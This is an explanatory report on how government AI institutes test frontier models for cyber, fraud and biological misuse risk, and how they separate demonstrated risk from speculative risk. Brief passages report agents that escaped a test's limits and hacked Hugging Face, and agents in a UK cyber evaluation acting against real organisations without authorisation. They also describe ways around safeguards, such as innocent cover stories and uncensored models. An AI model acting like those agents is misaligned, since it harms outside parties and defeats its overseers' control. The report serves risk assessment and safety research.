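# How government AI institutes assess real-world threats from new models and separate demonstrated risks from speculative ones

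## The institutes, the question they answer and the kinds of evidence

Government AI institutes test advanced AI models for abilities that could lead to serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The two oldest are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test models before or after release and pass the findings to the company that made the model and to other parts of government, including national security agencies.

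Ministers and the public want to know how dangerous a new model is, but testers can measure only what it does when given a task under controlled conditions. Much of the confusion about AI risk comes from treating these test results as a measure of how dangerous the model is.

### Who does the testing, and what they can compel

The UK government launched UK AISI in November 2023, around the first international AI Safety Summit, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. A year after the launch, Oliver Ilott, then its director, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, reviewed its progress in *Our First Year*. They presented the institute as a way to bring measurement into a debate that had relied mostly on argument. If people fear that models might aid cyberattacks or resist human control, they wrote, "then let's measure that risk". By then the institute had evaluated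 16 models and was working with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Its place in government was somewhat unsettled in late 2026. At the end of November, the web page for the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), still listed the institute under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the address on a parliamentary letter from September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), shows that the minister for AI already held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and a different department.

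UK AISI sees unreleased models only when companies let it, because it has no legal power to make them share anything (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

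Companies also give testers different degrees of access. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute described its working methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wrote that high-quality testing needs a "helpful only" version of the model (one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch other protections off, a way to train the model further, and technical discussions with the company's own testers. Testing also needs enough time. A company that offers a few days with the public version has cooperated, but the testers will learn much less.

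Ilott and Leung had already mentioned a government plan to give the institute a basis in statute. In October 2026 ministers said they would explore stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They then tabled a new clause that, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The clause confers no power until Parliament passes the bill, and in mid-November the MPs still listed the lack of statutory access to models among the gaps in British law.

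CAISI began, also in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its new name in June 2025, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Lutnick had stated the policy at an awards ceremony that May: "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

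In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Morales (2026) reports in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now bears the body's official name, its third. Most of the body's published assessments carry the older name, CAISI.

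Access in the United States also depends on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and the Trump administration later renegotiated both deals, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Those agreements provide for testing before release and in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026), although NIST, in its summary of CAISI's duties, says the center leads unclassified evaluations.

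An institute needs no agreement with the developer to test a model whose files anyone can download. CAISI has assessed several Chinese models released this way, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which appear in a list of updates from NIST. The drawback is that by the time the institute can test such a model, everyone else can have it too.

Control over CAISI may be shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, but its own authority to examine a model still comes from agreements with developers.

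The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up within its own administration in 2024, has a different legal basis. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission authority over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require measures to reduce risk and impose fines, though the Act delayed the power to fine until August 2026.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI institutes across countries but has no power to compel anyone. Ilott and Leung counted ten institutes in the network just before its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members work mainly on shared testing practice, and they met in Seoul for that purpose in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

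### The basic terms

The institutes focus on *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time of testing. The newest model behind a popular chatbot is usually a frontier model, but no longer counts as one two years later.

A *path to harm* is the full series of steps from a person's intention, or a model's own action, to damage in the world. A burglar has to learn that a house is empty, open the lock, find something worth taking and sell it, so skill with locks is enough for only one of the steps. A *capability threshold* is an ability, defined in advance, that should trigger protective action if a model has it. Legislators similarly set the blood-alcohol limit for driving before the police stop any particular driver.

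*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they already had, such as internet search. If home cooks with recipe books and a search engine make a decent soufflé three times in ten, and similar cooks who also have a chatbot manage five in ten, the uplift is two in ten. The three in ten is the *baseline*, the result that the new one is compared with. A baseline can also be an earlier model's score.

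In *elicitation*, testers use prompts, tools, extra training or more computing power to bring out a model's full ability. An optician similarly tries several lenses before recording how well a patient can see.

An *agent* is a model with tools and permission to take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, an agent asked to arrange a weekend away might look up trains, compare hotels and fill in the booking forms. Testers often place agents in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where a model or a person attempts an attack from start to finish.

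*Safeguards* are measures that stop users from getting harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to get into a neighbour's email account. Anyone can download, run and alter the files of an *open-weight model*, so users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it.

Finally, *observed harm* is damage that has happened outside a test, with evidence that a model contributed to it. Similarly, a house fire counts against a make of heater only if investigators trace the fire to the heater, not just because there was one in the room.

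### Five kinds of evidence

Claims about AI risk rest on very different kinds of evidence. The order below reflects how much of the path to harm each kind covers. It is meant to help readers interpret the evidence and is not an official scale.

1. **A reasoned path to harm with no test behind it.** Somebody sets out how a model could contribute to damage, step by step. At the 2023 summit, governments agreed that powerful AI had the potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, and at that stage the case was largely of this kind. Such reasoning can tell testers what to look for. It cannot tell them whether any existing model can do it.

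2. **An ability shown in a controlled test.** A model answers the questions, finishes the task or gets through the simulated network. In 2025, for instance, UK AISI saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task for the first time. A success of this kind settles that the model can do that task under those conditions. Whether it could do so against a defended target, or in the hands of a clumsy user, is left open.

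3. **Uplift measured in people.** Researchers give one group of participants the model and another group only the usual tools, then compare how they do. Ilott and Leung likened these studies to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates standing in for the people of concern. The tasks must be harmless, so the result always concerns a stand-in for the dangerous activity. Methods are still taking shape: NIST has a draft guide to evaluating uplift out for public comment until February 2027.

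4. **Attempted misuse seen in the world.** Here there is evidence that real people have tried to use a model to do harm. Cavanaugh and Camilleri refer to news of terrorists attempting to weaponise language models. Mere interest is weaker evidence than an attempt. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, on rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. An attempt establishes intent, but the person may have failed, or may have learned nothing that a search engine would not have supplied.

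5. **Observed harm.** In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, as the chair of a Commons committee recounted in the House of Commons letter. The intrusion was real, whatever the agents' original task had been. Evidence of this kind covers the whole path, but only for the event in question. It gives no rate, and it arrives too late for the victim.

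A risk does not have to pass through these stages in order. The Hugging Face intrusion involved no malicious user, so there was no human attempt at misuse to detect beforehand and no uplift to measure. A higher number also does not always mean better evidence. A careful uplift study with many participants may deserve more confidence than a poorly documented incident in which the model's contribution is unknown.

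### Why "speculative" and "demonstrated" are not a simple pair

The same AI risk can be partly demonstrated and partly speculative, although public argument tends to treat these as separate categories. Help with biological weapons is one example. In December 2025, the UK government summarised two years of UK AISI's testing and reported that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Those results demonstrate the ability. The claim that somebody will use it to make people ill also depends on intentions, materials, practical skill and the chance of getting caught. A knowledge test provides evidence on hardly any of these, so that claim remains speculative until other evidence comes in, however high the score.

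In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government stated that the report was neither a prediction about the future nor "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". The report set out what models could do in controlled tests. In the same release, the AI minister said that the findings put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of thinking about AI, and the accompanying UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presented them as a way to cut through hype. These statements can both be true if the speculation was about what models can do. The tests measured that ability, but how often it would lead to damage was still a guess.

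The disclaimer about prediction also mattered. According to the press release, no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Within a year, the institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The earlier statement may still have been accurate about the models of 2025.

In the United States, NIST says that CAISI will concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The term most naturally refers to risks that a tester can investigate by experiment. Reading it as "demonstrated" would greatly overstate the agency's claim, which does not imply, for example, that a model has already contributed to a chemical attack.

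It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that an ability is harmless because nobody has recorded any harm from it. The ability may be harmless in practice, but there may also be no recorded harm because the model is only weeks old, safeguards are working, or no one has looked.

These limits help to explain why UK AISI does not certify models. In October 2024 its staff judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Part of the reason is that one success proves a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong prompt or gave the model too few tools. The institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out every capability that a well-motivated attacker might. The risk also depends on factors outside the model, which tests of the model alone cannot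 measure.

Ilott and Leung were firmer still a few weeks later, saying that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. They added that it cannot publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. So even if a company truthfully says that UK AISI tested its model before release, outsiders cannot infer that the model passed any test.

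## Setting out the path to harm and choosing the tests

Before choosing a test, an assessor has to work out how the harm would come about. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling, and wrote in its October 2024 account of its methods that without rigorous risk modelling "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks". A high score on a hacking test, for example, means little until someone has explained which attackers the model would help and what it would let them do that they cannot do now.

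### From a general worry to a testable question

The worry that AI will help hackers is too vague to test. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) explains in detail how to narrow such a worry down. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, drafted these voluntary guidelines mainly for companies that develop models. It released the second public draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

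NIST recommends that developers list "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile describes the people who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each one, and the harm that would follow.

How much a model could help an actor cause harm depends heavily on who the actor is. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from several kinds of non-state actor. These include an organised violent group with some funding, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor with little expertise or money. A model that explains basic laboratory technique could help the lone actor a great deal and the trained scientist hardly at all. The AI Security Institute also considers the type of actor when wording its tests. If the concern is misuse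 by a beginner, the questions should sound like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.

The assessor then lists the steps and looks for the one that currently stops most people, which NIST calls a bottleneck. Sometimes a model cannot ease the bottleneck. Controls on dangerous materials, for instance, may affect the real risk far more than anything a chatbot can explain. For cybercrime, which involves little physical work, NIST describes three ways a model could ease a bottleneck. It could automate slow work so that each attacker makes more attempts, raise the success rate of each attempt, or enable attacks by people who could not have carried them out before.

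The assessor also has to subtract the help people can already get elsewhere. NIST's guidelines cover only a model's "marginal risk", the additional risk it introduces. The comparison should include earlier AI models as well as search engines and ordinary hacking software.

Finally, the assessor defines the ability that would remove the bottleneck and decides how well a model must perform for it to count. The required reliability depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A model that usually fails can still help someone who can try thousands of inputs on a badly protected website, but an attacker facing a closely watched network may get only one attempt. In 2024 the AI Security Institute said it had begun to identify such capability thresholds. Its eventual goal was to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define in advance which results would count as above it.

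If testers choose the passing mark after seeing the score, they can make almost any result look reassuring or alarming. The institute therefore prepares and approves its methods, baselines, scoring rules and the expected form of its headline statements before it starts work on a new model. Researchers call this preregistration. Testers finalise the prompts later because they have to adjust them to each model.

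Some of this work will always be hard for outsiders to check, because detailed risk models often draw on sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Governments hold more of this information than companies do, which is a good reason for them to be involved, but they cannot publish much of it.

### A worked example: extortion

Suppose that criminals break into company networks, lock the files and demand money. All the numbers in this example are invented.

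Out of 1,000 attempts, 200 (20%) gain a foothold, meaning access to one machine. Of those 200, 10 (5%) take over the whole network. A quarter of those 10 victims pay, which gives 2.5 successful extortions per 1,000 attempts.

Suppose that a new model raises the takeover rate from 5% to 30% and changes nothing else. If every attacker uses it, 60 attempts reach a takeover and 15 end in payment. If safeguards stop 80% of attackers from using the model, the 800 who are blocked continue at the old rate and produce 2 payments, while the other 200 produce 3, for a total of 5.

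| Invented example | Attempts | Footholds | Takeovers | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Every attacker uses the model | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 15 |
| Safeguards stop 80% of attackers | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 |

The takeover step is the bottleneck. Perfect help with it would raise the original 2.5 successes to 50, compared with 12.5 for perfect help with gaining a foothold and 10 for perfect help with getting paid. An assessor with a limited budget should therefore test whether the model can take over networks before testing whether it can write a frightening ransom note.

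The same arithmetic can produce a threshold. If every attacker uses the model, the number of successes is 50 times the takeover rate. If officials will accept at most a doubling of successful extortions, from 2.5 to 5, the threshold is a takeover rate of 10%. With safeguards that reliably stop 80% of attackers from using the model, the rate could reach 30% before successes doubled. A capability threshold therefore always depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and often on an assumption about safeguards. NIST advises leaving a margin of safety, and a wider one where the risk is more severe or less certain. In this example, that might mean acting at 7% rather than 10%.

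This result assumes that the number of attempts stays at 1,000, although a useful model might attract new criminals, and that footholds and payments stay at their old rates. It also assumes that defenders do not respond, even though they may have the same model, and that the 30% takeover rate from the test holds on real company networks. Every success counts equally, whether the victim is a dentist or a hospital.

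The calculation with safeguards also assumes that attackers who get past the safeguards are no more skilled than those who are blocked, and that blocked attackers return to their old methods. If they could download an equally good open-weight model instead, the total would go back to 15.

NIST calculates that if a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, the attacker can in theory make 25% more attempts, because each attempt takes only 80% as long. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, since each extra target may be harder to break into, or larger, since attacks that take less work may tempt more people to try.

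*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage done. Following the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the researchers first estimated the harm with little or no AI, then estimated how an AI system with a given test score would change each factor. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied these estimates for one type of attack, and the researchers also used language models prompted to act as experts.

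In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The human estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chance of success. This is a reason for caution about the extortion calculation, which holds the number of attempts fixed.

### Arguing that a model lacks an ability

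A test result still needs an argument that connects it to the original worry. In other industries, this is often a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to British nuclear regulation in 1965.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to hacking. Researchers from UK AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote the template for an "inability" argument, in which a developer tries to show that a model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

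The argument starts with a broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer breaks this into specific risk models, each with an actor, a method and a target. The main example is the claim that the model cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the routes to harm that need the least skill, because a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones.

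Letting a novice attack a real power station would be unsafe, so evaluators next choose a *proxy task*, a safe task that needs similar skills. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. In each puzzle, the player has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. To set the passing marks, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. The developer then has to show that the model does not lift a non-expert to the apprentice's mark on either set, and that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities.

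Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument could fail even if every test result is correct:

- Evaluators may be under commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model does badly on.
- Separate scores may miss what a model can do when it combines several skills.
- Some attack methods are secret, so the developer may never have thought of the relevant risk model.
- A hostile state may have better data for further training than the testers had.

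Outside review and cautious thresholds help with some of these problems. The template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model quickly to deal with unforeseen forms of attack. This is weak protection for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

The template also treats each claim as simply true or false, a weakness that Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. If an argument needs four independent claims to hold and an assessor is 90% confident in each, the assessor should be only about 66% confident in the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work, but they chose not to put a number on acceptable risk because they thought it would imply more rigour than anyone could yet deliver. Murray and colleagues argue instead that publishing uncertain numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree.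 Both positions are reasonable, but a minister who receives a single figure may forget how uncertain it was.

An inability argument no longer holds once the model passes the test. The developer then has to argue that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model will reliably behave well, and these claims are harder to support.

### The types of test and the three tiers

The AI Security Institute described four main types of test in 2024. Automated tests need the fewest resources. In these, a model answers questions or completes longer written tasks, and another model marks the answers using an expert's marking guide. The institute can run many of these tests quickly, but they do not resemble the way people use AI, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

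Agent tests are also automated, but they give the model a longer practical task, such as a capture-the-flag puzzle. In expert red teaming, specialists probe what the model can do. They may work through a set scenario or start from an open goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far they get. The fourth type is the human uplift study. The institute uses these studies partly to learn what level of ability should cause concern, so that it can then watch for that level with cheaper tests.

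These tests usually involve a stand-in for the real harm, and the stand-ins vary in quality. NIST ranks an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system as a close match. Making a harmless substance with similar properties to a dangerous one is a safe proxy. The weakest stand-ins are tasks that are merely much easier than the harmful one. Failing such a task suggests that a model cannot do the harmful one, but passing it is little evidence that the model can.

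Testers often have very little time before a release, so the institute arranged its tests in three tiers.

| Tier | Work involved | Time needed | When testers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting | At the start, to find possible concerns |
| 2: Standard | Manual work to bring out abilities, new ways around safeguards and some expert red teaming | One to two weeks | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant increase in ability over the best earlier models |
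| 3: Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes with human uplift studies | Several weeks | When there is a large jump in ability or Tier 2 produces worrying results |

The institute called this a pilot and a work in progress. NIST similarly advises developers to start with inexpensive tests and pay for more precise ones if the first results are unclear or suggest a risk.

False alarms are manageable because the next tier can correct them, though this takes a few weeks. A missed ability is more serious because nothing then triggers the more careful work that might have found it. The AI Security Institute listed this problem as an open scientific question. A sensible precaution would be to send some models that look harmless through the higher tiers anyway, to find out how often Tier 1 misses an ability.

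A model's tier can also go out of date. Further training or new tools, such as web search, can change a model's abilities, so the institute proposed retesting after significant updates. It also suggested new tests when outside researchers find a better way to draw out those abilities.

### A real case: fraud and cybercrime

UK AISI's work on fraud shows how a set of tests can follow a path to harm. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) used British fraud law and records of past incidents to identify six stages at which a criminal might want information: planning, gathering intelligence on the target, creating false identities or documents, approaching and deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and expanding to more victims.

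The researchers chose romance scams, identity theft, and the impersonation of a chief executive to trick staff into sending money, partly because of how common or costly these crimes are. Romance scams alone cost UK victims about £106 million a year. For each crime, the researchers imagined three kinds of offender: a person with few technical skills, a person with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group. Police and policy experts checked the stages, the scenarios and the questions.

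Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed questions, two for every stage. The researchers wrote one version in which the user admits to planning a crime and another in which the user gives an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security. They tested 14 models in 20,088 combinations of question, model and settings, and ran each one five times. Another model marked each response from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured how ready the material was to use in a crime, and "information access" measured how much the response added to what a web search would provide. A refusal scored 1, generic information scored 2 for actionability, and material ready for immediate use scored 4.

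Most responses were of little use to a criminal. On actionability, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more. On information access, 67.5% scored 1 or 2, and 7.5% scored 4 or more.

The innocent cover story raised the average actionability score by 0.86 points and the average information access score by 1.20, while the offender's apparent technical skill made very little difference. Two of the models were "uncensored", meaning someone had trained them further to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their responses scored 4 or more on actionability. One of these models supplied backstories for fake dating profiles while reminding the user to be authentic and honest.

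Mai and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They tested only text, although much reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. They used only simple methods of getting around safeguards, and expect that a more determined effort would get more help. They relied on experts to judge what people could find with an ordinary web search, rather than measuring it. The study therefore measures how helpful the responses look to experts, which is weaker evidence of added risk than a comparison between groups of real people. The newest models tested date from 2025 and are no longer frontier models.

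The AI Security Institute's public summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, makes bolder claims than the study by Mai and colleagues. It states that most outputs created the same level of risk as a basic internet search, although the study did not measure this. It also attributes misuse risk to safety training rather than capability, and reports no trend with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. But Mai and colleagues found that, among models able to do this, responses with more reasoning gave more help.

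The summary adds that the high-scoring responses came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. The two uncensored models cannot account for this, because only 10.7% of their responses scored 4 or more on information access. Even if every model had supplied the same number of responses, these two would have produced only about a fifth of the high scores. The claim can be true only if ordinary open-weight models with weak safeguards produced most of the rest.

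The framework by Mai and colleagues provides a scale and a way to track models over time, but it also does not set a capability threshold, meaning a score at which a developer or a government should act.

### How much evidence should come before action

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act too early, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive evidence.

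Sayash Kapoor and colleagues have pressed for evidence of added risk, meaning that a model makes harm easier than existing tools already do. This requirement is useful because, without it, an assessor could call a model dangerous for repeating information found in libraries, and governments could impose costly restrictions that protect nobody. NIST adopted the same principle in its guidelines.

Stephen Casper and colleagues have replied that high standards of evidence can delay research into a risk. Good evidence of uplift requires money, access to models, and weeks or months of work with human participants. If a government will not fund the research or require access to models until someone proves the risk is real, the proof may never arrive. The risks that are hardest to study would then get the least attention, however serious they were.

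The parties would disagree much less if they said which action they have in mind. A worrying automated score is enough reason to spend two more weeks testing, and the three tiers work on that basis, but it is a poor reason to ban a model. It is reasonable to require strong evidence of added risk before imposing a burdensome restriction, but not before testing further. The hard cases are those where the possible harm is very large and collecting good evidence would take longer than the time left before release. The decision then depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, which further testing cannot settle.

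Judging models by the risk they add can also hide a large total increase if assessors compare each new model only with the one before it. Suppose that in the extortion example the takeover rate rises from 5% to 30% over five models, by five percentage points each time. The last model adds only 2.5 successes per 1,000 attempts to its predecessor's 12.5, which could seem tolerable even though the success rate has risen sixfold since the first comparison. Assessors can avoid this by comparing each model with both current tools and a fixed baseline from before the models existed.

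Other critics think the debate relies too heavily on capability tests. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that assessments also need to consider how attackers operate and how much damage would result. Murray and colleagues similarly object to thresholds because, if a test score triggers a safeguard and nobody has estimated the risk itself, nobody can say how much the safeguard reduced that risk or whether it was enough. NIST suggests checking past risk assessments against what happened after similar models came into use.

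## Testing chemical and biological assistance, from exam questions to the laboratory

Proxy tests for chemical and biological misuse range from exam questions to eight weeks of laboratory work. Models have done best on the tests that least resemble real work. In the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with a model were no more likely to finish the main tasks than beginners without one.

Most of the public evidence concerns biology. There are question sets for chemistry, but none of the laboratory trials described below involved it.

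### Questions with written answers

UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, people with PhDs or similar experience scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts, and performance in chemistry was quickly catching up.

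That 60% is a relative figure. It means that the best models scored about 61% in biology where the experts scored 38%.

The same caution applies to the institute's troubleshooting questions, which ask for advice on common problems in experiments. Experts scored 44% on these in biology and 38% in chemistry. According to the report, the most advanced models scored almost 90% higher than an expert score of 44%, which means they scored a little over 80%. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could.

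Troubleshooting questions are closer to real work than general knowledge questions, because experiments often fail and a beginner working alone has nobody to ask. But the person writing a question already knows which details matter. A beginner may not notice that anything is wrong, or may leave out the fact that would explain the problem.

UK AISI tried to close part of this gap with questions that combine photographs with the kind of text a novice would write. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three of these tasks, and models first outscored the experts in mid-2025. In November 2026 OpenAI released 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built on pictures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that everyday laboratory work produces.

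Models did less well against people in a recent chemistry test. *LabOPBench* (2026) compared eight models with people on 100 questions about laboratory decisions in organic synthesis, the building of carbon-based molecules. Participants with PhDs averaged 45.9% and undergraduates 31.0%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.7%, though developers have since released stronger models. When the researchers paired questions with the wrong images, the models' scores fell by 13 to 24 percentage points, so the models were making some use of the images.

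A claim that a model is "better than a PhD" therefore depends on which questions the testers asked and which PhD holders answered them.

### Written protocols

UK AISI asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for biological procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Other models mark the protocols out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component and would not work. The institute also checked selected protocols in a laboratory to see whether the marks were reliable. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

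Writing a whole plan is a harder test than answering a set of questions because all the steps have to work together. The laboratory check also makes it less likely that the graders were simply rewarding confident prose. But it covered only some of the protocols, and a protocol that works for a skilled scientist may not work for a novice, because skilled people fill small gaps in instructions without noticing.

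Stricter marking produces much lower scores. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and copy the result inside cells. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the protocol tasks. With ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it solved 36 at least once.

The models mostly failed through errors of judgement, such as leaving out a control (the comparison that shows whether an experiment has worked). They rarely failed because they lacked basic knowledge. Ten attempts from a model help only a user who can tell which one is right, and many novices cannot. *BenchBench-Cloning* warns that current systems are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

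UK AISI had found a similar weakness a year earlier. Models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to design a complete plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. For example, they might put the sequences in the wrong order.

### What "4.7 times the odds" means

In another UK AISI study, non-experts wrote protocols for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from genetic material. Some used a frontier model and others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The interval excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

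The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. If 10 people in 100 succeed, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 0.52, which is a success rate of about 34% (0.52 divided by 1.52).

The report does not give either group's success rate alongside the odds, so the starting rates in this table are invented.

| Invented success rate with internet alone | Rate with a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Range, at 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds |
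|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 2.8% to 7.4% |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 means nearly five times as many successes if hardly anyone succeeds without a model, but only about 1.6 times as many if half already do. The news site Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make success "almost five times more likely", which is true only in the first case.

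The article also said that UK AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the laboratory checks the institute describes covered selected AI-generated protocols. The figure of 4.7 refers to what people wrote and doesn't measure whether they could have carried it out.

A minister would need the starting rate to know how much the finding matters. In the table, the same odds ratio corresponds to between 3 and 32 extra successes per 100 people, depending on that rate.

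*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also found large benefits on computer-based tasks. It tested novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that had an expert score.

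The models often did better alone than novices did with the models' help. A model's high score may therefore overstate what a typical beginner could achieve with it, and may be a better guide to what a more practised user could achieve.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that catch dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models.

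The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

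The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: keeping cells alive and growing, joining pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

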